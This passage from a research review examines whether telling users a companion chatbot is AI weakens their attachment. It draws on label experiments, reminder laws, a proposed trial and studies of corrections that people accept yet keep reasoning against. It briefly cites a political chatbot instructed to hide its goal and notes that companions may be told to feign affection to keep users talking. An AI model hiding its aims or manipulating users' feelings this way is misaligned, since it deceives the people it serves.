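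*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants shared an emotional experience and received a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but some participants were told that theirs came from a human and others that it came from an AI. Participants rated the replies labelled as human as more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. These results held for short and long replies, instant and delayed ones, and different language models.

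The size of the penalty depended on what the reply expressed. According to *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, a summary from one co-author's institute, the Harvard Business School AI Institute, replies that showed an understanding of the person's feelings scored almost the same under either label. Replies that claimed to share those feelings, or to care about the person, lost more when people thought an AI had written them. Companions typically make such claims, so a user who doubts that software can care should find their messages less moving. But many attached users, such as those Chen and colleagues surveyed, have no such doubt and seem to interpret the word "AI" differently from Rubin's participants.

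Rubin and colleagues also gave people a choice between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human. Many chose to wait for the human, and some were willing to wait just for a human to read what they had written, without replying. For these people, knowing whether they are talking to a human matters in itself, whatever its effect on attachment.

### Labels that people do not believe

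The obvious explanation for the label effect is that people respond according to who they believe wrote the message, and some of the evidence supports this. In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, some participants suspected, without prompting, that an AI had helped write the reply labeled human. The more they suspected this, the less empathic and supportive they found the reply.

But a label can affect even people who do not believe it. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which people talked to two chatbots, one introduced as a human called Sam. Most participants suspected that both were chatbots. They still told Sam more about themselves, found that conversation more comforting, and rated Sam as more capable of feeling and acting. The researchers attributed these differences to Sam's introduction as a human, since few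 people were deceived.

This result lends some support to Bores's case for reminders. If an introduction can change how a conversation feels without changing what people believe, a reminder might too. However, Sam's introduction came before the conversation and gave people a human character to respond to. A notice in the third hour leaves the companion's name, manner and history unchanged, so the user has to keep in mind that the companion is artificial while everything else on the screen suggests otherwise.

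### People who choose an AI

Most label experiments don't let participants choose who answers them, as companion users can, and having that choice changes how people respond to an AI they know to be an AI. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) had people choose repeatedly between two decks of cards, accurately labeled "HUMAN" and "AI", that contained sympathetic replies to a described misfortune. Across four studies, participants picked the human deck more often, but when they picked the AI deck, they rated its replies as better and felt more heard by them.

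Participants decided when to use the AI, so their ratings of it may have come disproportionately from people who were open to it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, published in August 2026, Shi, Fang and colleagues asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather share it with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of that preference. Everyone knew which kind of partner they had. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in another, and the main analysis covered 944 people.

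Participants rated the AI above the human partner only if they had asked for an AI. Those who had asked for a human but got an AI found it about as empathic and enjoyable as a human stranger. The two groups rated the AI differently even though it treated them the same. When the researchers had a language model score its replies for empathy, the scores did not depend on which partner the person had asked for.

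People who asked for an AI expected it to give slightly less emotional support than a human but to be far less judgmental and more likely to keep things confidential, so for them the AI label counts partly in the partner's favor. Companion users are more like this group than like students who have just learned that their assigned partner is an AI, so the label effects in the earlier experiments probably overstate how much disclosure would affect them.

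Shi and colleagues then asked participants whom they would choose to talk to next time. Of those who had talked for five minutes to an openly labelled AI, 70.1% chose an AI over a human stranger, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human for the same time. The difference appeared both among people who had originally wanted an AI and among those who had wanted a human.

The comparison is less alarming given what the same people wanted at the start. About 68% of those who talked to the AI had asked for an AI beforehand, so the share rose by only two or three points. Among those who talked to a human, that share fell from about 62%. Most of the difference therefore came from people who talked to a stranger, found the stranger less judgmental than they expected, and moved away from AI. For anyone hoping to loosen an attachment to AI, a good conversation with a person did more here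 than the AI label did.

A single five-minute conversation with the AI raised people's rating of how much emotional support an AI could give by almost a full standard deviation. Among those who had wanted a human, the rating rose to the starting level of people who preferred AI. The conversation raised the low expectations that may explain much of the label effect.

The change also appeared over a longer period when Shi and colleagues analysed choices from the month-long ChatGPT trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The share who would choose an AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned to personal topics and by 9.5 among those free to talk about anything, but barely changed among those assigned to impersonal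 topics.

These are stated preferences, and nobody recorded whom participants turned to afterwards. Still, everyone in that trial knew they were using ChatGPT, and everyone in the British trial of relationship-seeking chatbots knew they were talking to an AI while their attachment grew. An AI label can make a stranger less appealing at first, but daily experience then counteracts this effect.

### Before, during or after the conversation

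All these labels came before the conversation. The best-known evidence on later disclosure comes from sales calls. In the 2019 field experiment *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues had either human workers or a voice chatbot make structured sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. The chatbot sold as much as proficient human workers when customers did not know it was a chatbot. When it identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers became curt, the calls were much shorter, and customers thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

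Disclosure reduced sales less when it came later in the process, and when customers had more experience with AI. Both findings fit the German experiment, in which the label seemed to make people put less into the conversation. A customer who learns at the start of a call that the caller is a machine can decide not to engage, but one who learns at the end has already heard the whole offer and formed a view of it.

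The 80% fall in purchases after early disclosure is hard to compare with a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in closeness, though, because buying is a yes-or-no decision and a small loss of goodwill can lead many people to refuse an unsolicited offer. They also lose nothing by hanging up, whereas someone attached to a companion has a strong reason to stay. The experiment is therefore better evidence about timing than about how far a notice would reduce companion use. Even the latest disclosure it tested came at the end of a single call, without an established relationship.

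Revealing that a partner is an AI after a week of conversation is closer to the case of an existing bond. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of romance scams, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 people chat with two partners for seven days. The participants believed that both were human, but one was an AI. When the researchers told them so, 20 of the 22 correctly identified the AI, compared with about 11 expected from guessing.

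Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias. Participants had overlooked or explained away oddities during the week, which looked like obvious signs once they knew an AI was involved. Victims of human romance fraud also often recognise the warnings only afterwards. Identifying which of two partners is the AI is also much easier than suspecting, unprompted, that either of them is. Either way, participants stopped believing that both partners were human as soon as they learned that one was an AI.

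Participants' feelings may not have changed as quickly as their beliefs. After the reveal, one wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." This participant accepted the correction but still called the partner a friend. The comment reads like grief or shock, and either would suggest that the participant was attached to the partner when they learned it was an AI. But a single comment written just after the reveal can't show whether the participant missed the partner a week later or felt only embarrassed.

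This participant had also believed in a particular human being with a life outside the chat, then learned that no such person existed. Most companion users would not experience that loss. If someone has always known that their companion is software, a reminder is unlikely to upset them as much or to break the bond in the same way.

### The measurement still missing

The label experiments show that telling people at the start that a stranger is an AI makes them feel somewhat less close, less heard and less cared for. They do not show how existing closeness changes when someone learns their partner is an AI, because they compare different people who held different beliefs from the outset. Someone who has reached 4.5 with a supposed human and then learns the truth might drop to the 3.7 of a person who expected little from an AI, fall well below it out of anger at the deception, or stay near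 4.5.

Kleinert and colleagues came close to testing whether learning that a partner is artificial undoes the closeness people already feel. Across their two experiments, 166 students read a language model's answers believing them to be human. The researchers emailed all of them the truth two weeks after data collection ended, but did not ask them again how close they felt to their partner. Data collection ran from early March to mid-June 2024, so the first participants may have waited almost four months for the email.

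The same email told more than 80 other students, who thought they had been talking to an AI, that a human had written the answers. Ratings from both groups after the email would have helped test whether closeness simply follows belief. If it does, closeness should have risen in this group and fallen in the other. If closeness had not changed in either group, the original conversation would have mattered more than the later correction.

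A repeat of the experiment could settle this easily by telling a random half of the participants the truth immediately, then asking everyone about closeness again the next day and a month later. Comparing the informed and uninformed halves would separate the effect of the news from ordinary forgetting, which probably erases most of the closeness from a 15-minute exchange. Testing a bond of several months would be harder, since ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers deceive people about a friend for that long.

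## Arguments that reminders fail or do harm, and arguments for them

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion piece that reminders could hurt some of the people lawmakers want to protect. Laestadius studies public health at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Campos-Castillo studies media and technology at Michigan State University. Their piece, "Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky", appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They inferred the harms from research on how people bond with chatbots, and no trial of reminders has measured them.

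In *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, UW-Milwaukee's announcement of their paper, the researchers accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts if companies word and time them carefully. Their doubts concern people who "knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation".

### Users who already know

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo start from the finding that people in relationships with chatbots know they are talking to an AI and become attached anyway. Interviews and surveys of companion users support this. People who talk to other kinds of chatbot also seem to know without being told. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat briefly with a bot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no label, while another saw a prominent AI label before the chat and a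 banner throughout it. In every group, 98–99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and nearly 30% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing a label. The label made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt toward the chatbot or how far it changed their minds.

Bores argued for New York's law on the grounds that users know the facts but lose sight of them. A banner that stays on the screen should help with that, and Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. In their study, 2,610 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw no banner, and others saw "This chatbot is AI, not human" throughout the chat. The banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured, including how understood, validated and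 cared for people felt.

Two other groups saw a longer warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one group's warning added that this could harm their relationships and well-being. People in both groups trusted the chatbot slightly less and were slightly less inclined to use it again (by 0.11 to 0.18 of a standard deviation). But they felt just as understood and were just as sure that they had been right in the quarrel.

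This is the closest existing test of New York's notice, and it counts against Bores's argument. But participants had only one short chat with an unfamiliar chatbot, so it doesn't show whether a notice weakens an attachment that has already formed.

### Whether a reminder encourages confiding

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also suggest that reminders could strengthen attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because a machine will not judge them, tease them or spread gossip at school or work, and confiding brings people closer. Reminding users that they are talking to a machine might therefore encourage them to confide more.

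Some users do give this reason. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), Karen Shen, Dongwook Yoon and colleagues at the University of British Columbia studied Reddit posts by people who thought they might be addicted to chatbots. One user wrote, "I can't hurt it the same way I could hurt a real person," but only three posts made this point. According to the review *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, human-like features in counselling chatbots sometimes make people disclose less. In *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, Frei and Sparzynski (2025) write that knowing a system is artificial can increase disclosure, particularly among socially anxious people.

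The label experiments suggest the opposite. In the German study by Kleinert and colleagues, students who thought their partner was an AI wrote less, and what they wrote was no more personal. In another experiment, people disclosed more to a chatbot when it was introduced as a human. The effect may depend on who is confiding. Someone afraid of being judged may open up to a machine, while a student doing a task for a study may have little reason to.

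The argument's second claim, that confiding deepens the bond, has better support. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, people assigned to discuss emotional topics came to rely on the chatbot more than those assigned to discuss politics did. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) also cites longitudinal studies in which bonds with AI deepened as people disclosed more and felt the chatbot respond to them.

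This argument is in some tension with the previous one. If users already know that the companion is artificial, that knowledge already affects how much they confide. A reminder could make them confide more only by bringing the fact to mind, which is also how Bores expects it to reduce attachment. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo therefore can't dismiss Bores's theory merely because users already know the companion is artificial. They also need evidence that thinking about that fact has the effect they fear rather than the one Bores hopes for.

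### Sadness and suicidal thinking

A reminder might sadden someone without weakening their attachment, just as mentioning his wife's death may hurt a widower without making him love her less. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry most about users who have nobody else. They support this concern by citing a "bittersweet paradox of emotional connection with AI", in which users draw comfort from a companion and are sad that it is not human.

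The phrase appears to come from Li and Zhang's *Finding love in algorithms* (2024). They used computational methods to analyse more than 35,000 screenshots and posts from a Reddit forum for Replika users, sorting the interactions into seven types and looking for six basic emotions in each. Posts about intimate moments with a companion tended to be bittersweet. In Yale Scientific's *Love in the Digital Age*, they describe users as torn between feeling loved and feeling sad that the love exists only in a virtual space. Li said that moments when the companion seems less than human may make users realise they are talking to a machine.

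The study is reasonable evidence that love and sadness occur together in these relationships, but weak evidence about reminders, because it did not examine any. But it also found that users' posts expressed more fear when they confided deeply and the chatbot seemed to have a mind of its own. A reminder might reassure those users.

Two users' accounts illustrate the worry. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) said, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because it felt as if there was no one else. A Reddit user studied by Shen and colleagues wrote that "the hardest part is knowing it isn't real". This user remembered crying about the time spent on something imaginary, but kept going back because it felt good. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo predict this outcome, in which the thought hurts and the habit continues. But both users had the thought without a reminder.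 How much a reminder would add depends on how often such users already think about it, which nobody has measured.

The most serious claim, which has the least evidence, is that reminders might increase suicidal thoughts. In Higley's interview *Ask the expert* (2026), Campos-Castillo said that isolated users who are told their one companion cannot be reached in this reality might see suicide as a way to "join" the companion. A young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message. Campos-Castillo also mentioned two teenagers who died after regularly talking to chatbots and had both written a phrase used in an online community about moving to alternate realities. She acknowledged that outside stress and mental health problems may explain both the chatbot use and the interest in that community, and she did not link any of the deaths to a reminder.

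The fear also concerns users who think their companion exists somewhere else, and telling them it is not human does not contradict that belief. Still, when the possible harm is this grave, weak evidence can be enough to justify a precaution with little downside. Withholding a routine notice while someone is talking about suicide is such a precaution, since nobody expects the notice to help at that moment.

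### Confused users, children and honesty

The clearest case for reminders concerns users who don't know that a chatbot is artificial, whereas Laestadius and Campos-Castillo write about users who do. In UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, Shen said that some users do not realise chatbots are not real "because they're so convincing". The British Columbia researchers suggested reminders within the chat as one design change that could help. But their study did not test reminders, and at least some of the users quoted in it knew that the chatbot was not real.

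Children may have more to learn than adults from a disclosure. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 two conversations in which a chatbot comforted a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot was affectionate and said it cared, while in the other it gave similar advice in an impersonal tone and mentioned that AI does not experience feelings. The adolescents rated both on scales from 1 to 5.

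| Rating by adolescents | Affectionate chatbot | Impersonal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Likeness to a human | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likability | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The gap in closeness is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, more than twice the effect of the AI label in the German experiment. But the impersonal chatbot also avoided speaking as "I" and made no promises to be there, and those differences may have mattered more than the statement about feelings. The adolescents were also reading someone else's conversation. The researchers concluded that the two styles seemed similarly helpful, although the gap in helpfulness was larger than the gap in trust.

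Adolescents who preferred the affectionate chatbot had worse relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the impersonal one or liked both. So the children most likely to become attached may also be the least likely to want an impersonal chatbot, which is a reason to regulate how chatbots speak to children instead of leaving the choice to them.

Honesty is a reason for disclosure whatever the effect on attachment. Some people care a great deal about it, like those in the study by Rubin and colleagues who chose to wait for a human reply. Honesty strongly supports a clear disclosure at the start and truthful answers later. It gives weaker support to a notice every three hours, since an adult who understood the first disclosure is not being deceived in the third hour. Repetition makes more sense if users' beliefs change over time, as beliefs about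 AI consciousness did in the British trial.

Honesty might also require telling users what the system is for. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. This roughly halved the chatbot's influence, from about 13 points on a 100-point scale to 6.3, and people rated it 5 points colder. If a company had instructed its companion to express affection or keep users talking, the app could disclose that too. Nobody seems to have tested this with companions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that such disclosures may become less effective with repetition and that they depend on companies telling the truth.

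### When a reminder should appear and what it should say

A rule requiring reminders at fixed intervals, as in New York, is easy for companies to follow and for regulators to check. But the reminders appear regardless of what the user is discussing. One might interrupt a conversation about dinner or appear just after someone has described a bereavement.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to study when companies should pause reminders. They suspect that reminders do the most harm when a user is lonely or upset. Frei and Sparzynski, who research technology law, suggest that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. The two proposals conflict because users are often distressed in the conversations where a bond grows.

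China has tried to handle dependence and distress differently. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes national rules in force since 15 July. When a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the company must display a pop-up saying that the content is AI-generated. When a user shows extreme emotions, it must instead offer calming content and encourage them to seek help. The rules also call for a notice about time spent every two hours of continuous use. Liu Xiaochun, a Chinese academic, told Xinhua (2026) that systems should remind users who start to confuse virtual and real relationships that "This is a machine, not a real person."

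This is more sensible in principle than a timer, but it relies on software to distinguish dependence from distress, and a dependent user may well be distressed. It also directs reminders at the most attached users, whom Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to harm most.

The wording of a reminder also matters. According to Frei and Sparzynski, North Carolina's proposed SB 624 would require a companion to tell users that it is neither human nor sentient, that it is a statistical model built to imitate conversation, and that it has no preferences of its own. *AI companions risk over regulation with state legislation* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, quotes a further statement that chatbots are "incapable of experiencing emotions such as love or lust". Users would also have to acknowledge that they understood what the companion was. The bill went to a Senate committee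 in March 2025, and LegiList's *SB 624* (2025) still lists it there. Its sponsor introduced another chatbot bill in May 2026.

Unlike New York's notice, these statements address what many attached users believe, so they could both weaken a bond more and hurt users more. New York's notice does not include such a statement, although Campos-Castillo's interview describes it as doing so. The objection that reminders cause distress may therefore apply better to North Carolina's wording than to the law in force.

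A companion could also just answer truthfully when a user asks what it is. Utah already requires something similar of mental health chatbots, according to Frei and Sparzynski. This informs users who want to know and interrupts nobody. But a user who is certain of being loved may never ask, and a truthful answer does not always create distance. The Reddit user who kept questioning a companion called Wren about its code fell more deeply in love. Truthful answers are worth requiring for honesty's sake, but there is little reason to expect them to reduce attachment.

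### The trial that would settle the matter

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people who already have an AI companion to receive reminders or not. Such a trial would be feasible, since *Living with AI Companions* (2026) recruited 1,182 active users of Character.AI for a survey, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. Of those 439, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. A trial would have to keep following people who quit, because quitting is one of the outcomes lawmakers care about.

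Researchers could recruit people who have used the same companion for several months and randomly assign them to four groups. The first would see no messages after an initial disclosure. The second would see a neutral message at regular intervals, such as a notice that the app had saved the conversation. The third and fourth would see reminders at the same intervals, one using New York's wording and the other stating that the companion has no feelings. If the second group used the app less than the first, the interruption would be the cause. Any further drop in the third or fourth group would be due to the reminder's content.

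The trial should last at least three months, because people may stop noticing a repeated reminder. It could use the questions that Kirk and colleagues asked about separation distress and feeling understood, along with the app's usage records. A brief question about mood after each reminder would show whether reminders sadden people, especially those with few friends. Counting how often users discuss personal matters would show whether reminders encourage confiding.

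Ibrahim and colleagues planned for 700 people per group to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. A trial with four groups of that size would need 2,800 people to finish it, so about 7,500 would have to start if people dropped out at the same rate as in the year-long Character.AI survey. An effect on suicidal thinking would be much harder to detect. If 1% of users had serious suicidal thoughts during the trial and reminders raised this to 1.5%, researchers would need roughly 7,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. An independent safety board would have to watch for serious suicidal thoughts throughout the trial.

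A company could not lawfully withhold the notices from users in New York, so the trial would have to take place somewhere that does not require them for adults. Some of the state laws taking effect in 2027 will require regular reminders for everyone, and others only for minors. Researchers could also compare how adults' use of companions changes in the two groups of states, provided that companies don't show the same notices everywhere.

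## Corrections that people accept but keep reasoning against

A disclosure can weaken an attachment only if the user believes it and goes on believing it. But people can accept a correction, remember it, and still rely on the false claim when they explain what happened, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. The effect is usually small. It has little bearing on most reminders, because a user who always knew that a companion was software has no false belief about that to correct. It matters more for specific claims the companion has made, such as that it missed the user.

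### The warehouse fire

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, psychologists at the University of Michigan, published the standard experiment in 1994. Their participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. The messages said that the fire might have started with a short circuit in a closet, and that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials there. A later message corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty and never read about the materials. Both groups remembered the text about equally well, but the group that read the correction mentioned the materials far more often when explaining the fire.

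Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It’s false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, repeated the experiment online with 44 French-speaking adults. Some of them read that the closet had held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and seven messages later that it had been empty. For each of six questions about the fire, everyone then divided ten points among four answers according to how plausible each seemed. One answer to each question fitted the withdrawn claim, such as the storage closet when the question was where the explosions had probably happened. A reader who gave those answers four points on five questions and two on the sixth would score 22 out of 60.

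Readers who had seen the false claim averaged 21.7, and the control group averaged 15.8, close to the 15 points that an even split would produce. Seeing the false claim added about six points out of 60, even though these readers had also read that it was wrong. The difference is 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the 1.52 in the original experiment. With so few participants, the true difference could be anywhere from almost zero to about 1.3 standard deviations.

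Larger reviews suggest that the typical effect is much smaller. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, false claims still had some influence after they were corrected, but the correlation was only 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, and barely statistically significant.

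Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found that corrections moderately reduce belief in false claims (a correlation of 0.35, or about three quarters of a standard deviation). The two results are compatible, because a correction can greatly reduce belief in a claim and still leave people slightly more influenced by it than if they had never heard it.

Corrections worked much better against claims researchers had invented for experiments (0.48) than against misinformation already in circulation (0.14). People have no stake in an invented claim, but they may have heard a real rumour many times and want it to be true. An attached user's belief that a companion cares for them is more like the real rumour.

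Researchers still dispute how well corrections work for claims about science. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended their less optimistic meta-analysis against criticism from Butler and colleagues. That meta-analysis pooled studies of debunking with studies of continued influence and belief perseverance. The pooled average is hard to interpret if some studies test whether a correction helps and others test whether it removes every trace of the claim.

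### Why a withdrawn claim lingers

One explanation is that people understand an event by building a mental model of it, in which the parts explain each other. Paint and gas in the closet would explain the explosions and the intensity of the fire. Without them, the model no longer explains either, and people seem to prefer a complete story that is wrong to a correct one that is incomplete.

If this is right, a correction should work better when it supplies another cause, and people should easily drop a false claim that explained nothing. Johnson and Seifert found evidence for the second prediction in a separate experiment. Readers kept using a discredited claim when it helped explain the event, but not when the text had only mentioned the same thing in passing.

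Another explanation is that people fail to retrieve the correction. The correction does not erase the claim, so both stay in memory and compete. A question about the fire brings the paint and gas to mind automatically, while remembering that the closet was empty takes some effort. Someone who doesn't make the effort answers as if they had never read the correction.

On this account, people should rely less on a corrected claim when something prompts them to check their memory, and more when the claim is very familiar. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were less effective when people had met the claim several times beforehand, and when the correction came after a delay, which gives the claim time to become established.

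Both explanations are probably partly right. Giving people another cause reduces the effect, as the mental-model account predicts, but seldom removes it completely, even though it fills the gap left by the correction.

### What makes corrections more effective

Researchers at the University of Western Australia compared several remedies in 2010. They gave 125 psychology students a story about a minibus accident in which the passengers were elderly people returning to their nursing home. Four of the five groups later read that the passengers were not elderly. Fifteen minutes after they finished reading, the students answered questions about the accident, and a scorer counted the answers that relied on the passengers' age, up to a maximum of 20. An answer saying that people struggled to get out because they were frail, for example, counted as one.

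| What the students read | Average references to elderly passengers |
|---|---|
| No correction | 5.06 |
| Correction only | 4.04 |
| General warning beforehand that reported facts may be unchecked, then correction | 3.36 |
| Specific warning beforehand about the continued influence effect, then correction | 2.12 |
| Correction adding that the passengers were college hockey players | 2.22 |

The bare correction reduced references by a fifth, which was not statistically significant. The specific warning, which described the effect and gave two examples, reduced them by 58%, and naming the real passengers reduced them by 56%.

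A second experiment combined the specific warning with the hockey players and lowered the average to 1.04. Even so, 17 of the 42 students in that group referred to elderly passengers at least once, while none of the students who had read about hockey players from the beginning did.

The researchers also asked some of these students whether they had believed the correction. The ten who believed it made 1.30 references on average, and the seven who doubted it made 1.29. The groups are tiny, but they show no sign that believing a correction was enough to stop people reasoning from the claim.

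Other remedies have done less well. In early experiments, wording the correction more clearly, repeating it, or explaining how the mistake had arisen did not help. Laurent and colleagues have since listed repetition among the strategies that work, citing *Correcting false information in memory* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2011), which varied how strongly readers learned both the false claim and its correction. Extra detail seems to help when it gives people something to put in place of the claim. Walter and Murphy found that corrections appealing to coherence did particularly well (a correlation of 0.55).

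They also found that rebuttals after the event (0.38) worked better than forewarnings (0.16). The specific warning in the minibus experiment did work, but it was added to a correction and told students exactly which mistake to avoid. The general warning, which is closer to "be careful what you read", added little to the correction. A company that wanted to warn new users would therefore do better to describe what the companion will say than to advise caution.

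Psychologists' earlier worry that corrections could backfire, leaving people believing a false claim more strongly than before, now looks exaggerated. One proposed reason for backfire was familiarity, since a correction has to repeat the claim and people tend to believe what they have heard often. In *Correcting Vaccine Misinformation*, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson looked for backfire caused by familiarity and by fear in corrections of vaccine myths and found neither, adding to mounting evidence against the familiarity effect.

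A company that told users "your companion does not miss you" is therefore unlikely to strengthen the belief that it does. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry that reminders will make lonely users sad or encourage them to confide more. Those objections remain open, because both harms could occur even if users believed nothing false.

### People who know a video is fake

A deepfake is a video generated or altered by AI that appears to show someone doing or saying something they never did. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments, with 673 people in total, to test whether people disregard a video when they know it is a deepfake.

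In the first, 75 people watched a deepfake of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting that he had taken a bribe. Just before watching, they read that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". Another 100 people watched a version in which slot machine noise covered the confession. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning it was impossible to say.

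The warned group averaged 0.87 and the control group averaged −0.40. Some warned viewers may have distrusted the warning, but the average was also 0.87 among the 52 of 75 who said afterwards that they thought the video was fake. More than half of these 52 judged Carter guilty and gave the video's content as a reason.

In the second experiment, the specific warning still removed a little over 60% of the deepfake's influence. People who saw the video without a warning averaged 2.14, those who also saw the specific warning averaged 0.62, and the control group averaged −0.29. A general reminder that deepfakes exist did almost as well (0.73), although it did not make people more likely to think this video was a deepfake. The reminder may have made them more cautious about the confession without changing what they believed about the video.

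Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge an important weakness in these results. Carter does not exist outside the experiment, so the fake video was a fiction inside a fiction. Participants may have treated the confession as part of the story, much as filmgoers call a character a murderer while knowing that nobody died. Their written explanations showed no sign of this, but the experiments cannot rule it out.

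*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result from two experiments with 1,250 people each. Their deepfake showed a supposed witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning reduced its influence but did not remove it. Some viewers also heard a voiceover describing the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. When they were warned as well, the video still influenced them about half as much as it influenced unwarned viewers who heard her described as a respected doctor.

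Spearing and colleagues suggest that the video kept its influence because somebody had driven away from the crash and the story included no other suspect.

People can sometimes discard false material completely. Spearing and colleagues cite a study in which a misleading AI-written article stopped influencing people when a warning that AI makes mistakes was combined with a later correction. The warning alone did not remove the article's influence. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), homemade deepfakes gave some viewers false memories of invented political scandals. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting measurable change in their beliefs or memories after debriefing. A debriefing gives people a full explanation from those who made the fake, far more than a label offers.

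### Accusations against a person

Judgements of people seem easier to correct than explanations of events. Ecker and Rodricks (2020), in *Do False Allegations Persist?*, gave participants a list of things a fictitious university student had supposedly done. Most were neutral, such as playing tennis, but some participants also read that he had slapped his girlfriend. When the researchers withdrew this allegation, it no longer affected how participants rated his character or what they expected him to do, even when his name suggested a cultural background stereotypically associated with domestic violence.

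In one tentative exception, the withdrawn allegation seemed to affect a more indirect measure, how participants rated a picture of his face. People may correct a deliberate judgement but keep a vaguer impression that they don't connect with the allegation.

Later results are mixed. In *Did he or didn’t he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) ran three similar experiments, each with a different accusation against a man named John, such as an affair with his best friend's wife, that was later withdrawn. They made the accusation harder to dismiss by adding a detail that fitted it, such as a visit to a marriage therapist. The withdrawn accusation still affected participants' judgements of John in one experiment, but they fully discounted it in the other two.

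The effects of corrected accusations against politicians seem to last longer. In *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (Mickelberg et al., 2024), people rated fictional candidates lower after a corrected accusation than candidates who had not been accused, and still did so up to two days later. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which a corrected story about a donation from a felon hurt a politician only among supporters of the other party. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that the effect of a withdrawn claim may last longer when the claim fits what people already believe.

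The slap was a single accusation in a list of ordinary behaviour, so participants could discard it without rethinking anything else. But a companion's claim to care about its user fits with hundreds of other affectionate messages, and a user who stops believing it has to reinterpret all of them.

### Applying this to companions

For the few users who think a human is typing, a reminder contradicts a false belief. The experiments suggest that most of them would largely accept a clear correction but might still catch themselves wondering how the companion's day had gone.

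The effect also extends to what companions say about themselves. Suppose a user returns after a weekend away and the companion writes that it missed them. The user later reads that the program has no experiences between conversations, and accepts this. Before the next trip, the user still worries that the companion will be lonely, and logs in from the airport.

A researcher could measure this as in the warehouse fire experiment, by asking users how their companion would react to a month's absence and counting the answers that mention loneliness. No such experiment seems to exist. Some of the users Chen and colleagues interviewed felt guilty about neglecting their AI. That would fit this pattern, but they may simply have believed that it had feelings.

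If the mental-model account is right, a flat denial would leave the user wondering why the companion wrote that it missed them. A better correction would explain this, perhaps by saying that the model learned to write affectionately from human conversations, or that the company instructed it to. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr roughly halved a political chatbot's influence by showing people its instructions, which fits this idea, though they did not test it. North Carolina's proposed notice, which describes the companion as a statistical model built to imitate conversation, comes closer to an explanation than New York's.

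The retrieval account gives some support to Bores's argument that users know the facts but lose sight of them. People believe false claims less when they remember the correction, so repeating it could help. But the reminder has to contain the right correction, and New York's reminder does not.

A companion may also repeat a claim after it has been corrected, which these experiments mostly leave out. In the story of the fire, nobody mentions the paint again after the correction. But a companion may write the next morning that it missed the user, and write it again the morning after that. Each message makes the claim more familiar, and the user may want to believe it.

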